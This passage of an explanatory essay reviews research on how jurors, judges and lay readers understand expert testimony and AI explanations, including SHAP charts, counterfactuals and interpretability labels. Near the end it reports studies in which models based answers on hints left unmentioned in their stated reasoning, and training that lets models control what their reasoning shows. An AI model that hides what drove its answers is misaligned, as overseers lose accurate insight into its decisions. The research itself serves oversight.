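| Are mitochondria inside the cell's nucleus? (no) | 70 | 67 |
| Is the match irrelevant because many others could be the source? (no) | 51 | 51 |

Discussion helped jurors with some facts but not with the value of the match, which mattered most to the verdict. They could still reason about the science. The researchers had written a half-brother on the defendant's father's side into the story to mislead jurors. No expert or lawyer explained why the half-brother couldn't be the source, but 90% of jurors worked it out.

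In a more detailed analysis of the answers about probability, Kaye and colleagues found that 40% of jurors agreed after deliberation that the match was worthless because other people could have left the hairs. This is far more than the 7% to 17% in earlier studies, probably in part because the defense lawyer had made that argument. The researchers had kept the prosecutor's fallacy out of the prosecution's case, so the experiment can't show which mistake jurors would make more often if each lawyer encouraged one.

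The recordings also suggest that 40% is too high. Jurors rarely called the match irrelevant. More often they said that other matching men left a reasonable doubt, which is sensible to consider. One juror replied that the 57 matching men would not all be six feet tall with a scarred face. Without using a formula, this juror combined the match with other evidence in the way Bayes' rule does.

The number of jurors who committed the prosecutor's fallacy is harder to estimate. About half agreed that there was "about a 1% chance" that somebody else was the robber, but they could have reached that figure by weighing all the evidence. Kaye and colleagues compared jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of people with jurors who did not. In the first group 55% agreed with the 1% figure, against 39% in the second, and they used the difference, 16 percentage points, as a very rough estimate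 of how many committed the fallacy. Some jurors who committed it might have agreed for other reasons anyway, and allowing for this raises the estimate to about 26%. But both estimates are uncertain, because neither expert's figures would lead to exactly 1%. The FBI's, for example, would give 0.02%.

A high score could also hide a misunderstanding. The defense's expert had explained that some people carry more than one version of their mitochondrial DNA, so near matches have to count. The prosecutor wrongly replied that this didn't matter because the defendant was not such a person. About two-thirds of jurors rejected the prosecutor's claim on the questionnaire, but in the recordings several jurors repeated it and other jurors agreed.

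### Flawed studies and opposing experts

Readers of an AI evaluation also need to notice when it is poorly designed. Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group, a comparison group that does not receive the treatment. It is presumably harder to notice, without a prompt, that a study lacks one.

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested whether 248 adults eligible for jury service could recognize flaws in a study that an expert described in a written harassment case. Participants thought less of the study when it had no control group. They did not notice when the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result, or when the experimenter knew which result to expect. Both of these unnoticed flaws can easily occur in tests of AI. A company might test its new model on easier questions than it used for the old one, or have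 the people who trained the model grade its answers.

Courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to reveal flaws in a study. Kovera and colleagues (1999) found that cross-examination did not make students more sensitive to a study's quality. Austin and Kovera (2015), however, found that questions explaining the scientific problem helped people recognize a missing control group. Lawyers evidently have to mention a flaw and explain why it matters.

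Levett and Kovera (2008) gave community members a case in which a defense expert relied on either a good or a poor study, with or without an opposing expert. People recognized the better study as better. The opposing expert made them more skeptical of both studies but did not help them distinguish between the two.

Two later experiments seem more encouraging. Mitchell and Garrett (2021) found that a defense expert could cancel out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the method's error rates was less effective. But Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024) found that an expert who explained the limits of research on firearms comparisons reduced the influence of the prosecution's examiner.

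The results conflict less than they appear to. The two later experiments found that an opposing expert could weaken the prosecution's evidence. Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helped people tell good evidence from bad, which is a much better test of understanding. A critic who makes a board equally doubtful about a careful audit and a careless one has not helped it, so a board should ask a critic to explain what better evidence would look like. The two later experiments did produce different results on whether general criticism of a method works. One possible reason is that people trust fingerprints more than firearms comparisons, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

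### Tutorials and satisfying explanations

Jurors could also learn some of the science before they hear the experts. American judges in patent cases often receive a tutorial on the technology, usually arranged by the two sides. Hans reports that a few studies found tutorials and training helped people understand statistics and scientific causation. In a small test of a video about the patent system, viewers' knowledge rose dramatically, but some patent lawyers objected that the video favored the patent office's point of view and might bias jurors. An AI company that teaches directors how its safety tests work could similarly bias them by explaining only the tests it does well on.

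The Wilmington researchers tried more modest help, giving some juries a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006) reports that jurors with both notes and a notebook scored higher after deliberation than those who could only take notes. A glossary is cheap to produce, and unlike a tutorial, it can be consulted during deliberation.

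Andy Ridgway of the University of the West of England and colleagues tried using comics to explain forensic DNA. They showed 106 people a filmed trial in which an expert said that the defendant's DNA was on a light switch in the victim's home. According to Criminal Legal News' *Can Comics Help Juries Understand Complex DNA Evidence?*, none of them considered how the DNA might have been transferred there until they had read the comics. Forensic Magazine's *Study* reports instead that transfer was already their most common unanswered question before they read the comics. Either way, the expert had left out something they needed to know. But people read the comics after giving a verdict, so the chance to think again may also have helped.

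It is less clear what makes an expert's explanation persuasive. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three mock-jury studies with 1,853 participants in total. The researchers varied whether a DNA expert had a doctorate or a bachelor's degree, had handled the evidence, and was a man or a woman. None of these consistently affected verdicts. Participants who found the explanation more satisfying thought the expert was more knowledgeable and were more likely to reach the verdict the testimony supported.

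It is reassuring that people didn't defer to the expert just because the expert had a doctorate. But Gittings and colleagues define satisfaction as the feeling of having received a good explanation, whether or not it was one. People who already thought the defendant guilty may also have been more easily satisfied by an expert who agreed with them. The third study varied the expert's confidence, clarity and fluency, all of which a skilled speaker can achieve while explaining something false.

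Difficult language can affect verdicts too. Temple Law's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* describes an experiment by Bullock (2026) in which more than 1,000 people read expert testimony about financial fraud, written either with jargon or in ordinary words. Jargon made the testimony harder to process, and people who found it harder were more likely to vote guilty. They may have blamed the defendant for their discomfort. But the plain version replaced "fraudulent conveyances" with "debt transfers", which removes the accusation of fraud, so some of the difference may have come from the content.

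### Brain images and neuroscience wording

Researchers often show interpretability findings as pictures of a model's internals, which might make weak claims look more scientific. Psychologists have tested whether brain images have this effect. McCabe and Castel (2008) gave students short articles with faulty reasoning, such as the claim that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing math activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning somewhat more highly when the article included a brain image than when it had a bar chart or no picture.

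Many writers on law and neuroscience cited this result, but it did not replicate well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, a brain image raised ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Hook and Farah (2013) also found little or no effect in three experiments with 988 people. Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues (2011) tested brain images in criminal cases where the defendant claimed to have a mental disorder. Across four experiments with 1,476 adults eligible for jury service, the images did not affect verdicts or sentences beyond the effect of the expert's verbal testimony.

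Neuroscience wording has a more reliable effect. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain. The extra sentence made circular explanations noticeably more satisfying to people without training and to students in a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) pooled 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and found a small overall effect. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger for how satisfied people felt than for mock jurors' verdicts.

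The effect may not be limited to explanations that mention the brain. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people preferred explanations in several sciences when these mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, even if the addition explained nothing. A sentence about a "feature" inside a language model could have the same appeal. One way to test whether such a sentence explains anything is to delete it and see whether the explanation becomes less useful for predicting the model's behavior.

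Pictures may still matter when they are presented as evidence of something specific. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) found that students convicted a defendant more often when an expert said a brain scan showed he was lying than when the expert based the same claim on a polygraph or a heat-sensitive camera. But the difference disappeared when a lawyer questioned whether brain scans could detect lies. Using a model's internals to show that it is deceiving its users is similar, so whoever presents such evidence should say how often the method has been right on known cases.

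### Judges

Judges decide which experts a jury may hear, but few have studied science. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other things, whether an expert's theory was testable and how often the method made errors. Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about these criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening evidence, but only 6% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a test must be able to prove a scientific theory wrong. Only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

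These figures probably understate judges' understanding somewhat, because judges had to explain the ideas in their own words. But judges also did poorly when they had to apply the ideas. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study, and varied whether it had a serious design flaw. The flaws had no significant effect on the judges' decisions. Judges may also accept or reject a study because of its conclusion. Hans describes an experiment in which law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views.

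Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave federal magistrate judges a problem very similar to the AI alarm, in which a barrel had fallen from a warehouse and injured someone. Workers were negligent one time in 1,000. A barrel came loose 90% of the time when they were negligent and 1% of the time when they were not, so the chance that negligence caused this accident is about 8%. About 41% of the judges correctly chose the lowest range, 0% to 25%, but 40% chose the highest, 76% to 100%.

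The judges had all the numbers they needed, including the base rate, which many AI evaluations omit. If the problem had said that in 100,000 cases about 90 barrels fell because of negligence and 999 fell without it, the judges would have had little left to calculate.

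## Experiments with explanations of AI predictions

Unlike the judges in the warehouse problem, people who read an explanation of an AI prediction often lack some of the information they need, because every common type of explanation leaves some questions about the prediction unanswered. In recent experiments, lay readers mostly didn't notice what was missing.

### Three explanations of one rejected applicant

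In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit from 0 to 100. The model uses six factors, such as the share of payments the applicant made on time, and an applicant needs a score of 50. One applicant, Alex, scored 31. The other figures in this example are made up to show how each explanation works.

A feature importance chart divides a prediction among the factors behind it. A popular method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP starts from the model's average score and assigns each factor a positive or negative contribution, so that everything adds up exactly to the applicant's score:

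f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₆

Here f(x) is the score for applicant x, φ₀ is the average score, and φ₁ to φ₆ are the contributions of the six factors. For Alex, the sum might be:

31 = 52 − 11 (on-time payments) − 7 (credit used) − 4 (time since last late payment) − 2 (loans not paid off) + 2 (number of loans) + 1 (time since last application)

To calculate each factor's contribution, SHAP starts with values from other applicants, replaces them with Alex's one factor at a time, and records how much the score changes. The change can depend on the order. In a simpler model with only two factors, the score might fall from 52 to 42 when Alex's payment record is added, and then to 34 when credit use is added. In the opposite order, it might fall to 46 and then to 34. The payment record lowers the score by 10 points in the first order and 12 in the second, so its contribution is the average, −11.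 The contribution of credit use, calculated the same way, is −7. With six factors, there are 720 possible orders to average over.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. Alex might learn that the score would have been 50 with 90% of payments on time instead of 80%, and 45% of the available credit used instead of 70%. Both changes are needed, though other combinations might also work. Which combination counts as smallest depends on how the method weighs changes in payments against changes in borrowing.

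An individual conditional expectation curve shows how the prediction for one person would change if a single factor changed and the others stayed the same. Alex's curve for on-time payments might rise from 31 points at 80% to 40 points at 90% and 50 points at 98%. The curve for the number of loans might peak at four, the number Alex has.

Each explanation can answer only some of the questions Alex might ask:

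| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors affected the score of 31 most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did a factor's current value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the score rise if a factor increased? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same pattern hold for other applicants? | No | No | No |

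People can easily get these limits wrong. Credit use lowered Alex's score by 7 points because Alex uses a lot of credit, but someone who assumed that a negative contribution meant a low value would advise Alex to borrow more. The number of loans raised the score by 2 points, but a fifth loan would lower it. A factor with a steep curve isn't necessarily important either. The curve for time since the last application could be the steepest, but if Alex's value is typical, that factor hardly affected Alex's score of 31. The counterfactual can also leave out a factor that lowered the score a lot, because smaller changes to other factors were enough to reach 50.

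One "yes" in the table needs a qualification. Xuan and colleagues treated how Alex could reach 50 as a question people can answer from the curves, and people in interviews did so by adding up the gains from several factors. The total is reliable only if no factor changes the effect of another, which a neural network does not guarantee. The researchers' later experiment avoided this problem by asking about a single change.

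### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) raised doubts about whether explanations help lay people. Participants saw models that estimated apartment prices. Those who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when a model had made a large mistake, apparently because the formula gave them too much to think about.

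Chromik and colleagues looked for an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something well until they have to explain it. They showed SHAP explanations of individual predictions to people without technical training. Participants overestimated how much they had learned about the model and treated patterns in single cases as general rules.

These results did not show exactly what people misread. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether people understand what an explanation contains and whether they recognize what it leaves out. In the study, 200 people in the United Kingdom, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, judged statements about a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Each person saw four types of explanation. For each type, they marked two statements as "true", "false"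 or "cannot infer". The explanation confirmed or contradicted one statement and could not settle the other.

People judged 85% of the answerable statements correctly when they had a map of how two factors affected the prediction, 68% with a chart of the factors' overall importance, 53% with counterfactuals, and 50% with a display of the whole model. They were much worse at recognizing unanswerable statements. They did best with counterfactuals, recognizing 39%, but choosing randomly among the three answers would give 33%. "Cannot infer" was the right answer four times out of eight, but people chose it fewer than two times on average.

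The researchers chose two simple types of model whose workings are fully visible so that they could be certain every explanation was faithful. People still drew false conclusions from these explanations. Chromik and colleagues had found people generalizing from one case to the whole model. Here people also made the reverse mistake, using a chart about the whole model to draw conclusions about particular changes.

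With the importance chart and the full display of the model, people who wrongly thought they could judge an unanswerable statement were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't. People who did well on the answerable statements were not significantly better at recognizing the unanswerable ones. So a director who can describe a chart accurately may be no less likely to misuse it.

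Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people read too much into explanations in general. People who are confused by counterfactuals might choose "cannot infer" more often for every statement. This would lower their scores on answerable statements and raise their scores on unanswerable ones, even if they understood no better what a counterfactual leaves out. People also found the full display of the model hard to understand, yet they were not significantly better at recognizing its limits than at recognizing the limits of the easier charts.

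### Why more explanations did not correct the errors

People may misread a chart because it lacks information they want. Xuan and colleagues tested whether adding a chart with that information helps. In interviews of 70 to 90 minutes, nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning examined Alex's three explanations one at a time, answered the first four questions in the table above, and explained their reasoning.

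The nine participants mostly read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer. When the charts didn't, participants rarely said so and instead based their answer on an assumption about how the chart worked. All nine ranked the factors by the shape or steepness of their curves. Seven thought that the factors in the counterfactual must be the most important. Four used a factor's contribution to decide whether Alex should increase it. One of these four reasoned that because three factors had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex needed to raise them.

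The researchers call such explanations "leaky", after a term in software design for a simplification that works only until a user needs the details it hides. An importance chart works for someone who wants to know what affected a score, but someone who wants to know what to change needs to know how SHAP calculated the contributions, which the chart doesn't show. Jurors made omission errors in much the same way, by supplying their own answers to questions the instructions didn't address.

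The participants then saw all three explanations side by side. Together these contained the answers to all four questions, but people tended to choose a favorite and use it for every question. One participant had ranked the factors from the curves, then noticed that the importance chart gave a similar ranking and took this as proof that the curves could show importance. The similarity was only a coincidence in Alex's case. Another thought the number of loans had helped Alex because Alex was at the peak of that curve, and became more confident after seeing that the counterfactual did not include loans. A third could not make sense of the importance chart and ignored it.

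Finally, participants could ask questions of a chatbot that replied with a suitable explanation. This also left many errors uncorrected. One participant read an importance chart and still believed that the factors in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another insisted on using the curves to rank factors because they showed both the current position and what would happen after a change.

The new charts answered the participants' questions but did not show them why their earlier reasoning was wrong. A person who believes that a steep curve indicates an important factor has no reason to abandon that belief after seeing a second chart, especially if the two happen to agree. Nine interviews can't show how common this is, but they give a plausible reason why a longer report might not help a board. If an auditor supplies six charts, directors may misread the first and find support for that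 misreading in the other five.

### Stating the limits

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tries to correct the misreading first. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the user's question. If not, it explains why, then shows an explanation that can. For example, if a user asks which curve shows the most important factor, the chatbot replies that each curve varies one factor at a time and so cannot rank them, then displays an importance chart. The researchers based this on studies of how people give up misconceptions, which found that explaining why a belief is wrong and supplying the right answer works better than supplying the answer alone.

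An online experiment tested the system with 316 people. About half saw feature importance charts and half saw curves. Within each half, some had only the chart and a short note on what it showed, some could question a limited chatbot that explained what could not be learned from the chart, and the rest used the full system, which also supplied the second explanation. Both chatbot groups practiced on two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the chart, and for the other six the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

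The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions within and outside the chart's scope.

| What people had used | Importance chart, within scope | Importance chart, out of scope | Curves, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 67.6 | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chart and its limits | 79.2 | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Chart, its limits and a second explanation | 80.4 | 65.7 | 60.6 |

The out-of-scope questions about the importance chart had three or four possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about 28% of the time. People who saw only the chart did no better. With the curves, people did worse than random guessing, presumably because a rising or falling line so strongly suggests an answer.

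People with the full system did not succeed just by answering "cannot tell" to everything, because their scores on within-scope questions also rose, by 12.8 percentage points for the importance chart and 13.4 for the curves. This suggests that people can learn to recognize what an explanation leaves out without losing sight of what it contains. (The paper's overall score of 49.3% for the importance chart alone must be a mistake if the separate figures are right, since they would average 44.3% over the ten questions.)

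Some of the gain over the chart alone may have come from practice. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. They were instructed to find out what the chart could and could not show, and were given suggested questions very similar to those in the test. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two chatbot groups, which had the same instructions and took about the same time. The second explanation raised recognition by 16 percentage points for the importance chart and by 26 for the curves.

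It is less obvious why a second explanation should help people see the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues suggest that comparing the two makes their differences clearer. Someone who has seen a real ranking of factors may more easily accept that a set of curves is not one. People may also benefit from no longer having to force an answer out of the wrong chart. Even so, people who had used the full system missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions minutes later, and nobody tested them after a week.

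Despite the improvement, people did not rate the charts as significantly easier to understand after using either chatbot. Those who learned only the limits of the importance chart rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same chart alone. An AI company that asked directors whether its charts were clear could therefore be discouraged from stating their limits, because doing so might lower the ratings. Adding the second explanation removed the difference in ratings.

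The chart on the screen did not contain the answers to 77.5% of the questions that people typed. People with an importance chart most often asked what the applicant should change. A rejected applicant would naturally ask this too, but an importance chart does not show it. An organization could collect such questions from its readers before it chooses an explanation, instead of defaulting to a familiar chart.

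A printed report cannot respond to its reader as a chatbot does. Every chart came with a short note describing what it showed, but this was evidently not enough. A note that listed what the chart did not show, and pointed to the page that did, would be closer to the successful version, but the experiment did not include one. The chatbot relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to choose an explanation, and it chose correctly for 83 of a sample of 100 questions. A careful author who checks the notes in advance could do better, but only for questions the author expects.

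### Predicting an algorithm without an explanation

People can also learn about a system by watching what it does. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that whether this works depends much less on the complexity of the computation than on whether people already have an idea that matches the algorithm's behavior. Some researchers have assumed that it works only for simple systems, and the 2021 study of apartment prices seemed to support them. Popowski and colleagues propose three conditions, all of which must hold.

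| Condition | Meaning | A feed that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes to mind easily | Ranks posts by how much of their punctuation is commas |
| Compact | One idea covers the whole rule | Ranks posts by likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way | Ranks posts by likes, with random errors in the counts |

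"Aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety, where it usually concerns whether a system pursues the goals that people intend.

The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants saw political posts that their algorithm had placed near the top or bottom of a feed, but they were not told how it ranked them. They then practiced predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and were told whether they were right. The final test used the same task without feedback.

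People predicted correctly 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others, when guessing would give 50%. They predicted even the least predictable of the five algorithms that met the conditions correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the other 20. One of the five ranked posts by a large language model's assessment of their writing quality, which takes far more computation than counting first-person pronouns, as one of the other 20 did.

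This changes how one should read the earlier finding about simple formulas. A model with two factors is easy to predict if they form a familiar idea, but people can fail to predict even a short formula if it matches nothing they would think of. This suggests that regulators may do better to ask companies for models whose behavior follows a recognizable rule than for simpler models.

The third condition makes part of the theory true almost by definition, because a person who has found the right concept and applies it exactly as the algorithm does must predict correctly. People often found the concept from examples alone, which is more informative. In the five successful groups, 61% described the rule completely or nearly so, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups. Those who described it completely were right 97.5% of the time.

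Discovering the rule was therefore the main difficulty. If people had failed to discover a rule, an explanation could presumably help just by naming it, because anyone who knows that a feed ranks posts by commas can count the commas. An explanation could do much less about random errors. Nobody received an explanation, so the experiment did not test this.

People can also predict an algorithm's behavior well without understanding its rule. About 8% of participants scored at least 80% with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the real rule, because different rules often produce similar feeds. Ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity in 85% of the pairs. If the algorithm ranked by writing quality, someone who thought it favored polite posts would have done very well, but would have been wrong about a polite, badly written post. A director who has watched several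 successful demonstrations of an AI system may likewise have inferred a rule that fits only the cases in the demonstrations.

The test was also fairly easy, because each pair contained one post that the algorithm ranked very high and one that it ranked very low. Safety decisions often depend on the cases in between, or on rare failures. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an algorithm's errors often requires knowing how it works internally, which their theory does not cover. For example, someone who knows that a medical assistant "gives cautious advice" might correctly predict 99 of its answers in 100 but miss the one that harms a patient.

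### Explanations that a reader can check

Concept bottleneck models produce explanations from familiar concepts. Such a model first estimates concepts that people have named, then uses only those estimates to make its prediction. A model that identifies birds might first estimate wing color and beak shape. A person can check the estimated wing color by looking at the bird.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack. A model suggested moves based on the cards. Its concepts were facts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some players saw only the suggested move, others also saw the concepts, and others could change the concepts with a slider and see whether the suggestion changed.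 Half the players used a model that recommended the right move 98.9% of the time, and the other half used one that was right 81.3% of the time.

Players who saw the concepts made better moves. With the accurate model, 91.0% of their moves were correct, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. But each group had only about 13 players, and the difference was statistically significant only in a test that assumed in advance that concepts could not make players' moves worse. A standard test would probably not have found it significant.

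The sliders did not significantly improve players' moves, but they did lead players to agree with the model more. In rounds where players changed a concept, they followed one of the model's suggestions 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% in other rounds. More agreement without clearly better play may mean that experimenting with a model makes people trust it more than they should.

Players did use the sliders sensibly in one respect. They made about two-thirds of their changes to the inaccurate model and kept correcting its misread cards throughout the session. They could do this because they could see the cards. Alex could check whether the bank had the right payment record, but could not check whether that record should have taken off 11 points. Concept explanations seem most useful for catching a model's factual errors, and less useful for judging how much weight it gives each fact.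 Players also rated how well they understood the explanations, but the experiment did not test whether they could predict what the model would do.

Examples are another kind of explanation that people can check for themselves. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 people handwritten numerals in Kannada, an Indian script that was presumably new to most of them. For each numeral, people saw three examples of the class the model had assigned it to, and judged whether the model was right. The model was wrong in half of the 36 cases.

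One group saw the examples that the model treated as most similar to the numeral in question, while the other saw typical examples of the class. People shown typical examples judged 70% of the cases correctly and took about 13 seconds per case, compared with 65% and about 16 seconds for the other group. They were better at spotting the model's mistakes and just as willing to accept its correct answers.

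It makes sense that similar examples would hide mistakes. Suppose a model mistakes a badly written 4 for a 7. If it displays the 7s that look most like that 4, the mistake will look reasonable. Displaying typical 7s instead would make the mismatch obvious. Written evidence about an AI system could hide mistakes in the same way if a company defends a doubtful classification of an incident by citing only the past incidents that most resemble it.

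People shown typical examples judged the system more accurately than people shown the other kind, but they did not find the examples more helpful or trust the system more. Their lack of extra trust may be a good thing, since the model was wrong half the time. The experiment had no group without examples, so it can't show that either kind was better than having none. A model in real use would also usually make far fewer mistakes, and people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them.

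### From online volunteers to boards and juries

Most of these participants were paid online volunteers who spent about 15 minutes on a task. In the earlier study by Xuan and colleagues, 64% had at least a bachelor's degree, and those with more education were somewhat better at reading the explanations and recognizing their limits. A jury might therefore do worse than these results suggest, though a board probably would not. However, the effect of education was small, and a degree did not stop people from reading too much into a chart.

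The participants also had no real stake in the outcome. Someone whose own application had failed would have more reason to study the chart, and a director might worry about being sued. Having a stake could make people more careful, but it could also make "cannot tell" harder to accept as an answer, because a person who has to vote may be more tempted to find a definite answer in the chart. None of these experiments compared people with and without a real stake.

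The systems were also small. The credit model had six factors, and the disease models had at most seven. A reader can consider six factors one at a time, but not the billions of numbers inside a large language model. Over-reading is probably at least as much of a problem with larger systems, because explanations of them have to leave out more. It is harder to say whether stating the limits would help as much. With six factors and three kinds of chart, the researchers could anticipate nearly every question and prepare an explanation that answered it, but for a language model, a suitable second explanation may not exist.

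None of the participants could discuss the explanation. In Arizona, other jurors or the judge corrected almost half of comprehension errors, so one skeptical member might stop a board from misreading a chart. But jurors made many of their corrections by pointing to the text, and an importance chart has no text that rules out the mistaken inference. The mock jurors in Wilmington were no better at judging the relevance of a DNA match after deliberating. If most of a group makes the same mistake, as all nine people did with the curves, discussion could just make them more confident in it. Researchers could test this by giving mock boards a chart and the same ten questions before and after they talk.

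Many explanation methods have not been tested on users, even online. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and excluded 84 because they contained no evaluation with users. Researchers also have no agreed way to do such evaluations. A hospital board that receives an explanation from a commercial system should therefore ask whether anyone has tested it on people like the board's members, and whether the test included questions that the explanation could not answer.

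## Experiments with language models' stated reasoning and internal features

A credit model produces only a score, so someone has to add an explanation. A language model can write its own explanation in prose, which lay readers find easier to follow than charts. Researchers can also look inside the model for what caused an answer and present what they find as labels and diagrams. The two explanations of the same answer sometimes conflict.

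### What a model writes and what researchers find inside it

Many language models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves the answers because the model can build on what it has already written. People also read the chain of thought as an explanation, although that isn't its main purpose. A model can also write an explanation after answering, if a user asks for one, but that explanation cannot have influenced the answer.

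Users often see only part of the reasoning, or none. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models returned neither by default. A director who reads a summary has to trust that it matches the reasoning, and that the reasoning matches what produced the answer. Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to how models reach their answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows.

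Interpretability researchers instead trace circuits, the paths by which features inside the model influence one another and its answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how Anthropic's researchers traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Texas" and "say a capital" together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

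The replacement is the most important part of that experiment because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. The method can also reveal things that the model's answers would not. For example, Anthropic found that the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active when researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages.

### How a feature gets its label

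A feature is a pattern whose activity is high on some words and at or near zero on most others, and it has no name at first. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) describe a typical way to label one in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. Their software collects the words on which the feature is most active and gives them to a second AI model. That model writes a short label, such as "country-related terms", which then appears in a diagram of the circuit.

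In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an influential way to score such labels. A language model is given only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of some new text. The score depends on how closely the predictions follow the real activity. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0.

Suppose a feature has the label "Texas". This invented example compares its real activity on six words, on a scale from 0 to 10, with what somebody might predict from the label:

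| Word in the new text | Real activity | Predicted from "Texas" |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 9 | 9 |
| Houston | 8 | 9 |
| Texan | 7 | 10 |
| Oklahoma | 4 | 0 |
| oilfield | 3 | 0 |
| banana | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.89, so the label would get a high score. But the feature also responds to Oklahoma and to oil, which the label doesn't mention. The second AI model received only the strongest examples, which didn't include those words. If the feature influenced an answer about Oklahoma, a reader of the diagram would see "Texas" and probably conclude that the model had confused the two states.

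A label based on what activates a feature also doesn't describe how the feature affects the model's answer. Suppose an auditor reports that a "deception" feature was active while a model wrote to a customer. The label may be based on the feature activating on crime novels and news about fraud, in which case the model could be processing a customer's complaint about a scam. An inactive feature wouldn't prove honesty either, because the model might deceive people in ways that don't involve that feature.

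Short labels can also be hard to tell apart. When Eidt and Feldhus traced how a model completes "The capital of France is", their diagram included features for "country-related information", "country-related terms" and "country-related phrases" in successive parts of the model. The labels are in plain English, but a lay reader can't tell from them how the features differ.

### Misreading a true account and believing a false one

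In Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 using two internal paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

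ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* attributes the mismatch to training. The model learned to describe addition from text in which people explain the school method, but it developed its own way of adding separately. The false explanation is therefore not evidence that the model intended to deceive.

A reader given the true account might take "estimates the rough size" to mean that the model only guesses, and stop trusting it with sums. A clearer sentence would fix that, but it wouldn't help a reader given the school method. "Carry the 1" is already plain, and a reader who understands it perfectly will still be wrong about how the model adds.

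Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a statement that an expert thinks the answer is B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarizes studies in which models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A juror who read that reasoning would see a plausible argument for B. To discover that the hint caused the answer, someone would have to ask the question again without it.

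Du and colleagues also cite more encouraging work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If so, written reasoning deserves more weight on hard problems than on easy ones, though lay readers may be unable to tell which problems are hard for a model.

### Which sentences mattered

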